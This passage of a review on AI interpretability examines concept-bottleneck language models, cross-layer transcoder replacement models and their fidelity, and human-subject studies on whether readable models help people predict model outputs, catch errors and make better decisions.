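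Steering tests, which add a concept's vector to the hidden states to push the text towards that concept, also give mixed support. After the main training run, roughly a third of the concepts tested never activated, however strong the push. A language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept and on its quality. Steering scored 1.07 for concept expression and 0.97 for quality, while describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59.

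Madsen and colleagues then trained the model to respond to steering. One loss term rewarded it for activating the added concept, and another for choosing words typical of that concept. The scores rose to 1.25 and 1.06. The model became more useful, but the higher scores are weak evidence that the labels are true, because the training rewarded the behaviour that the test measures.

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* reports that suppressing selected concepts cut harmful outputs from 80% to 29%. If that test used the suppression method in the technical report, it has the same limitation. The method pushes the hidden states away from a concept, but it also directly lowers the logits of words associated with that concept. Lowering the logits of words about explosives would make it harder for the model to write bomb instructions, whether or not the concept had played any part in producing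 them.

Retraining a small version with the concept labels shuffled among passages, as Park did for images, would be a more informative test. If the remainder stayed as small as before, its size would not indicate whether the names are right. Outsiders can't easily run this test because Guide Labs published code for running the model but not for training it. They can run the finished model, and in *Can You See What's Inside?* an engineer, Morishige, describes doing so on a desktop machine. No outside group appears to have published a controlled test of the labels.

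### Replacing layers of a finished model

The second route needs no concept labels and leaves the original model unchanged. Most language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process the information at each token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a readable substitute for all the MLPs in a model at once (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025).

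The substitute, a cross-layer transcoder, consists of units called features. Each feature reads the model's internal state at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. Training minimises the squared difference between the substitute's outputs and the real MLPs' outputs, plus a penalty for active features. The penalty leaves about a hundred features active at each token, out of as many as 10 million for an 18-layer model. Many features respond to something recognisable, and people name them after training.

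Replacing the MLPs with the substitute, while leaving the attention layers unchanged, gives a replacement model. This is a global surrogate, since it takes any text and predicts the next token. For the 18-layer model, the best version's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still gives a match rate of about 50%.

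The figure depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only cases where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, to exclude tokens that are too easy to predict. Agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. But because the test uses only correct predictions, it can't distinguish fidelity from accuracy. A replacement that was good at predicting text would also match the original, whether or not it repeated the original's mistakes.

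Small errors in each layer can add up to a large disagreement. If each of the 17 replaced layers independently had a 4% chance of spoiling a prediction, only about half of the predictions would be unaffected.

### Exact agreement on one prompt

A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining any one answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the scaling factors that keep its internal numbers in range, and the error the substitute makes at each layer. They then fix the patterns and scaling factors at these values and add the errors back in, so that every internal state and logit matches the original exactly.

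This agreement is guaranteed however bad the features are, as the running example shows. Take two linear explanations of f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ and give each an error term that makes it correct at (2, 3):

| | Output at (2, 3) | Output at (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Target, x₁·x₂ | 6 | 9 |
| x₁ + x₂, with an error term of 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 3x₁ + 2x₂, with an error term of −6 | 6 | 9 |

Both explanations are exactly right at (2, 3), so you can detect the first one's wrong slope for x₁ only by changing the input. The second is the tangent plane, which is wrong only when both features change.

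Ameisen and colleagues make the same kind of check inside the network. They push the original model's internal state in the direction of one feature, then compare the resulting changes in other features and in the output with those the local replacement model predicts. They call the degree of match mechanistic faithfulness. In one example, the model completes the acronym in the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The explanation traces paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their first letters to a "say DAG" feature. If the explanation is right, weakening the "Digital" features in the original model should make "DAG" less likely.

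The results across prompts were "generally qualitatively consistent" with the explanations, with some deviations. This is much better evidence than the exact match, because the test could have failed. But a change in the expected direction doesn't show that the explanation gets the size of each effect right or includes every important path.

The explanations are also long. Ameisen and colleagues prune each explanation graph to about a tenth of its features and other components, which keeps about 80% of the explained behaviour. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of components and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers group and summarise them by hand.

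Another limitation is that the method fixes the attention patterns, so the graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. In the acronym example, "National" has almost no effect in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly influences where the model attends, which their method can't show.

### Follow-up work in 2026

Some later match rates are much higher than 50%. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), which studied models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the replacement for the smallest model matched the original on 98.7% of tokens. The prompts came from a narrow set of memory tasks, where predictions are probably easier to match than the uncertain ones Ameisen and colleagues selected. The result is useful for studying those tasks, but it doesn't show that replacement models have become twice as faithful in general.

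Other groups report scores that are easy to mistake for match rates. Substitutes trained with *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library, reached a "replacement score" of about 0.8 on two small open models. This score is the share of influence on the output that travels through features. The other 20% or so passes through error terms, which nobody can read. The replacement score is similar to Steerling-8B's concept share, but it covers paths through the whole network instead of only the last step.

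Outside researchers can test this method, unlike Steerling-8B's concepts. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen list several independent implementations for open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. The method also needs only modest computing power. *CLT-Forge* trained a substitute for a 1-billion-parameter model in 17 hours on eight graphics processors.

According to independent tests in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, the substitute can replace a calculation with several steps with a sum of one-step calculations that gives the same result. Suppose that, in the running example, an early layer of the network works out whether the signs agree, and a later layer uses this to output "positive". A faithful substitute would need an active feature for each step. But a cross-layer feature can write directly to later layers, so the first feature could also produce "positive"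 and make the second unnecessary. The predictions would be identical, and the penalty for active features would favour the version with one active feature.

The researchers demonstrated this in a small logical model whose true steps they knew. They also found preliminary signs of it in real language models, where cross-layer substitutes and single-layer substitutes sometimes gave very different accounts of the same behaviour. Perturbation can detect the fault in principle. Changing the network's state between the two steps would change the real output but not the substitute's, because the first feature would already have written its answer. But the tester has to know where to make the change, and the shortened explanation omits the intermediate step.

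### What each route leaves unexplained

| | What it predicts | Agreement with the original | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | Hidden tokens in any text | Automatic, because it is the deployed model | The 32 layers that produce the hidden state, the remainder, and anything in a concept beyond its name |
| Full replacement model | The next token of any text | About 50% on uncertain predictions | The half that disagrees, and the attention layers |
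| Local replacement model | The next token of one prompt | Exact, because of the error terms | The error terms, the reasons for the attention patterns, and every other prompt |

The two routes explain different parts of a prediction. For the acronym, a concept layer like Steerling-8B's might list "Organisations" and "Abbreviations" among the contributions to "DAG". It would give the same kind of explanation for every text, using concepts named in advance, but it would not show how the model assembled the letters. A local replacement model describes those steps, but only for one prompt, and a researcher has to work out what its features mean.

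Only the second route is available for a model already in use without retraining it. Someone building a new model could combine the two routes by fitting a transcoder to the layers below the concepts. Researchers could then trace what activates "Investing" and check whether it comes before the choice of "diversify" or follows from it, which could help settle the objection to Steerling-8B.

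## Whether people can predict and decide better with these models

Most of the tests described so far compare one function with another and don't involve people. A readable model could help people predict the model's answer to a new case (which researchers call simulation), notice when the model is wrong, or make better decisions than they would without it.

High fidelity doesn't guarantee that an explanation will help people predict or decide better. A linear model with 10,000 weights is a perfect explanation of itself, but nobody can add up 10,000 terms in their head to predict its output.

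Spotting errors also requires knowledge of the subject. In the running example, suppose cases with two negative inputs are not really positive. The two rules and default match f on every case, so they repeat its mistake at (−2, −3). A reader who knows the subject could see that the second rule is wrong, but other readers would only get better at predicting f's output, without noticing that it is wrong.

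The quality of decisions depends on when the person follows the model. If there are two classes,

accuracy with the model = p·a + (1 − p)·b

where p is the model's own accuracy, a is the share of its right predictions that she accepts, and b is the share of its wrong predictions that she rejects. If p is 0.8 and she accepts everything, she is right 80% of the time. If she catches half of the errors, she has to accept 87.5% of the right predictions just to do equally well.

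### Predicting the model's answers

Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec ran an early simulation test in their 2016 work on decision sets. They gave 47 students on a data-mining course either a decision set or an if-else list, both fitted to the same medical records. Each student answered ten true-or-false questions, such as whether certain symptoms were enough to be sure of a diagnosis under the rules. Each also wrote two descriptions of the patients the model would assign to a particular disease.

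| | Decision set | If-else list |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false answers right | 97% | 82% |
| Average time per true-or-false question | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Descriptions right | 81% | 17% |
| Average time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |

Students who read the list often forgot to account for the earlier rules. The gap in the descriptions is very large, but the two models came from different algorithms and made different predictions. For example, the list never predicted two of the six diseases. A cleaner test would compare one function written in both forms, as is possible for the running example. The questions also covered only what the rules implied, so the study gives no evidence about spotting errors or making decisions.

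Designing a fair simulation test is harder for a local surrogate. LIME's output includes a predicted probability for the case it explains, so a person asked about that same case can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore explained some cases and tested people on others. They balanced the test cases so that the model was wrong on half of them, so nobody could do well by guessing the true label. They also required an answer for every case, so that a method like Anchors could not benefit from applying to only a few.

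The participants were 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They gave 2,166 answers about neural networks that classified film reviews or predicted incomes from the Adult data. Hase and Bansal used two kinds of test:

- In forward simulation, students studied 16 cases with the model's predictions and then predicted its answers to new cases. They next studied the same 16 cases with explanations and repeated the test.
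- In counterfactual simulation, students saw a case with the model's prediction and had to say what the model would predict after an edit to the case. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

The table shows the change in students' accuracy, in percentage points, after they received explanations. Their accuracy beforehand averaged 62.7% for reviews and 70.7% for incomes. The prototype method explains a case by its similarity to a stored example, and the boundary method shows a series of edits that flips the prediction.

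| Explanation | Film reviews | Incomes |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's gain on incomes was statistically significant, with a margin of error of about 9 points. When Hase and Bansal grouped the answers by type of test instead, the only significant result was a gain of 9.5 points for prototypes in counterfactual simulation. The study therefore found two significant results in 20 overlapping comparisons, when chance alone would produce about one. The margins of error are also wide enough that the study could have missed useful effects, so it is weak evidence both for LIME and against the other methods. No group repeated the test without explanations, so practice may have contributed to the gains.

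In one of the failures, the model classed a review beginning "A bittersweet film" as positive, and the anchor's only condition was the word "bittersweet". The edited review replaced that word with "teary", so this local rule no longer applied and could not help predict the new output. LIME did not help either. It gave five words weights below 0.04 and had a baseline of 0.91, which suggested that small edits would not change the prediction, but it flipped to negative.

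Students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that explanations with higher ratings led to more correct predictions. The combined explanations were among the best rated but did not clearly improve predictions, so ratings are a poor substitute for testing whether an explanation helps people predict.

Tests with people are hard to run on a large scale, and Poché and colleagues describe a recent shift to using language models as the readers, despite the risk that the models ignore the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models, in a two-phase design based on Hase and Bansal's.

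### How many concepts people can handle

People can check a concept-based explanation only if they can recognise the concepts themselves. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, tested this with 125 crowd workers. Participants marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present in a photograph of a scene. A weighted sum of their marks gave each of four kinds of scene a score, and the highest-scoring kind counted as their prediction of the model's answer. Another group saw ten example images for each kind of scene and no concepts.

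| Explanation | Present concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

In the last column, every group scored above the 25% expected from guessing, so they all learned something about the model. But concepts were barely more useful than example images, which took less time.

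Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the true concepts gave the same answer as the model, so fidelity was 100% on the test cases. Participants did not have to do the arithmetic, but they still got more than a third of the predictions wrong, entirely because they misjudged which concepts were present. This is the most direct evidence that people can fail to predict a model's output even when the explanation is perfectly faithful.

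Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts. When participants could choose between simpler explanations and more faithful ones, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% preferred 64. Recognition had already fallen by 11 points between 8 and 16 concepts, while success at predicting the model hardly changed between 8 and 32, so people don't suddenly start to fail at 32.

Many concept bottleneck models, including the standard bird models and AnyBottle, exceed this number. A sparse final layer reduces the burden on readers, who can focus on the few concepts that contribute most to a prediction.

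### Catching the model's mistakes

A person who can simulate a model well may still miss its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices using a linear model. The model had either two features or eight, and participants saw either its predictions alone or its coefficients as well. For all but one of the apartments, every group saw the same prediction, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

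In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated apartment prices in New York, some of them without a model. The others guessed what a model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. Those who saw all eight coefficients guessed worse than people who saw none.

Being able to simulate the model better did not help people use it better. People who saw the two coefficients followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. On typical apartments, all the groups with a model did better than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying the model's predictions.

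The study tested whether people could spot the model's errors by using apartments with too many bathrooms, such as a one-bedroom with three. The model greatly overpriced that apartment because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who saw the model's coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who did not, even though the bathroom coefficient that caused it was among those shown.

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Effect of showing coefficients on correcting large errors |
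|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Less correction |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, to match typical US prices | Less correction |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | No guessing of the model's prediction | Less correction |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual mix of rooms | No significant difference |

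Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the effect to information overload. The fourth experiment supports part of this explanation, since a message that drew attention to the apartment removed the difference. But that experiment used only the two-feature model, and two coefficients are hardly an overload. Perhaps people focused on the model instead of the apartment. Under either explanation, asking people for their own estimate first and flagging unusual cases are remedies that are easy to apply.

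These experiments used one linear model and people with no special training, so the results may not apply to experts or to other kinds of readable model. They also tested only people who were handling one case after another. Readability hindered these people when they estimated prices, but it helped Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues look for faults in advance. They could see from the coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the unusual apartments.

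A smaller study gave people a better chance to find a model's faults. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, trained an explainable boosting machine to predict bike rentals and deliberately gave it too little data. The resulting curves were implausible in places, for example showing higher demand in strong winds. The 42 participants practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly, and learned the true number of rentals after each one. They then made predictions for new cases without feedback.

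Participants' average error was 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model, so they did correct it. They correctly answered 48% of questions about the model's behaviour (guessing would score 20%) and 33% of questions about its errors (guessing would score 17%). If they guessed at random whenever they did not know an answer, they knew about 35% of the answers about behaviour but only about 20% of those about errors.

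Everyone in the study saw the curves, so the study can't show that the curves caused the improvement. Most people know that few cyclists go out in a gale, and the feedback during practice would have helped participants without any explanation. Kruschel and colleagues mainly compared two aids for reading the curves, a chatbot and a written list of questions and answers, and found no difference between them in this preliminary sample.

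### Deciding with a readable model

Testing whether readability improves decisions requires a comparison group that gets the same predictions without the explanation. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) made this comparison for predictions of bike demand. When people could not change the model's predictions, the average error was 121.6 with the readable version and 137.0 with the opaque one. When they could adjust the predictions by 50, the errors were 105.8 and 113.4.

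Both differences favour the readable model, but they are small compared with the variation between people. With 40 to 52 people in each group, the first difference of 15.4 has a standard error of about 12, so it could easily be due to chance. Letting people adjust predictions had a larger, statistically significant effect, lowering the average error from 128.3 to 109.5.

Concept bottleneck models let people make more specific adjustments by correcting the models' concepts. Koh and colleagues only simulated these corrections. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues let people make them in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025).

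In one of two studies, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that recommended moves. Some also saw concepts such as the total value of their cards. With an accurate model, players who saw the concepts chose the textbook move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for players who saw only the recommendation. With a less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The combined improvement was barely statistically significant, and each group had only 13 people. Players who edited concepts did not do significantly better than those who did not.

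In the other study, 12 people with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images, using a model that was right on 70% of them. When they edited concepts, they agreed with the model's first diagnosis 65.6% of the time, compared with 81.8% when they did not. Furby and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust, because 65.6% is closer to the model's accuracy. But agreeing with a model about as often as it is right is only useful if the predictions people reject are the wrong ones. The participants who edited concepts were right on 78.6% of images and the others on 78.0%, so there is no sign that editing helped them choose which predictions to reject.

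Only 14 of the 93 edits changed the model's diagnosis. The edits often made the concept values more accurate without improving the accuracy of the model's output. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model weighted the concepts differently than the participants would have. Corrections by real users may therefore help much less than simulated ones.

### Emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, carried out much larger tests, with 705 participants. In the first study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people judged which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person had one of four levels of support:

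- no support
- the model's predicted label
- the label and the six concepts behind it, each marked as detected or not detected
- the same display, with the option to switch any concept on or off and see whether the label changed.

Each person classified ten items and received no feedback. The model was right on eight of them, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 80%.

| Support | Emails | Birds |
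|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none, but they did not differ significantly from one another. For birds, both concept groups did significantly better than people without support, while the label-only group did not. But neither concept group did significantly better than the label-only group, so the result doesn't show that concepts help more than the label alone. The concept groups scored only 2 or 3 points more than they would have by following the model every time.

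The effects were opposite for the model's right and wrong predictions, which the overall figures don't show. The table separates the bird results for these two cases. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the formula for accuracy with the model.

| Support | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 90% | about 50% |
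| Label and editable concepts | 89% | 60% |

All three kinds of support helped significantly when the model was right. When it was wrong, people with support seem to have done worse than people without it, though those differences were not significant and each person saw only two photographs that the model got wrong. For emails, fixed concepts did help people resist the model's errors. People who saw the concepts were right on 68% of the emails the model got wrong, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label.

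About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did so (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the bird study). The others mostly edited to correct the model's mistakes. In the bird study, people changed 33% of the concepts the model got wrong but only 5% of those it got right. In the email study, the figures were 22% and 9%.

Editing concepts was associated with better decisions only for birds. People were right on 88% of the photographs where they edited a concept and 79% of the others. When Bogani and colleagues excluded everyone who never edited, the editable group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%, significantly above the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). The same exclusion made no difference for emails.

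The 86% figure compares 56 people who chose to edit with all 85 people in the label-only group, some of whom would presumably not have edited if given the option. Those who edited may have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that more careful people should also have done better on the emails, and they did not. This supports their case but isn't conclusive, since care may matter more when comparing the markings of unfamiliar birds than when reading an email.

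A second problem is that the concept groups received information the other groups didn't. Their instructions for the email task listed which features suggest fraud and which suggest a legitimate message. A similar list for sparrows would be a short lesson in telling the two species apart. People might have benefited from such a list even without a model, but no group received only the list.

Exclusions were also uneven in the bird study. Of the 196 people Bogani and colleagues excluded for failing attention checks, 130 had no support and only 9 had editable concepts. The researchers then stopped assigning new participants purely at random, to even out the groups. Excluding more inattentive people from the unsupported group would tend to raise its accuracy, so the exclusions probably made the benefit of concepts look smaller, if anything. The results were the same for the first 400 people,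 who were assigned at random.

Editing may have slightly reduced trust. Overall trust scores did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who edited agreed less than the label-only group that the system could outperform a novice (medians of 3.5 against 4 for emails and 4 against 5 for birds, on a seven-point scale). This was one question out of eight, and the difference appeared only when non-editors were excluded. Lower trust doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, because the model was more accurate than people working alone.

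Visible concept errors can also lead people to reject correct answers. In an exploratory analysis of the bird data, people who could not edit the concepts tended to reject more of the model's correct labels as the number of wrong concepts rose. People who could edit them did not show this tendency. The difference between the groups was only just significant, but the pattern is plausible because someone who can correct a wrong concept may find that the label stays the same.

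### When a readable model helps

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models are most likely to help when the task is hard for the user, the concepts are easy to identify, and the user interacts with the model. All three conditions are reasonable, but they are based largely on a comparison of two tasks that differed in many ways.

The evidence on difficulty is indirect. People were less confident about birds, giving the lowest possible confidence rating to 7% of their answers, compared with 3% for emails. But their unaided accuracy was similar, at 73% for birds and 76% for emails, so the tasks differed more in how hard they felt than in how often people got them wrong.

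There is better evidence that the bird concepts were clearer than the email concepts. Two of the researchers marked the concepts independently and agreed on 90% of the marks for birds and 74% for emails. Bogani and colleagues had also selected photographs in which all six concepts were visible, which a deployed system could not do. Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants, who had no such help, missed more than a quarter of the concepts present even with a list of eight.

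The email model was also bad at detecting some of its concepts. On test emails, it found only 7% of the prompts to open an attachment and 24% of the requests for a reply, yet it labelled 92.3% of emails correctly. These missed concepts, as well as people's disagreement about the concepts, may explain why concepts helped less with emails.

Engagement is the hardest condition to meet, because people don't always edit when they can. In the blackjack study, 29 of the 52 players who could edit concepts never did. The apartment experiments also show that attending to the model can make people attend less to the case. Having users say which concepts they can see before showing them the model's values might reduce both problems, but none of these studies tried it.
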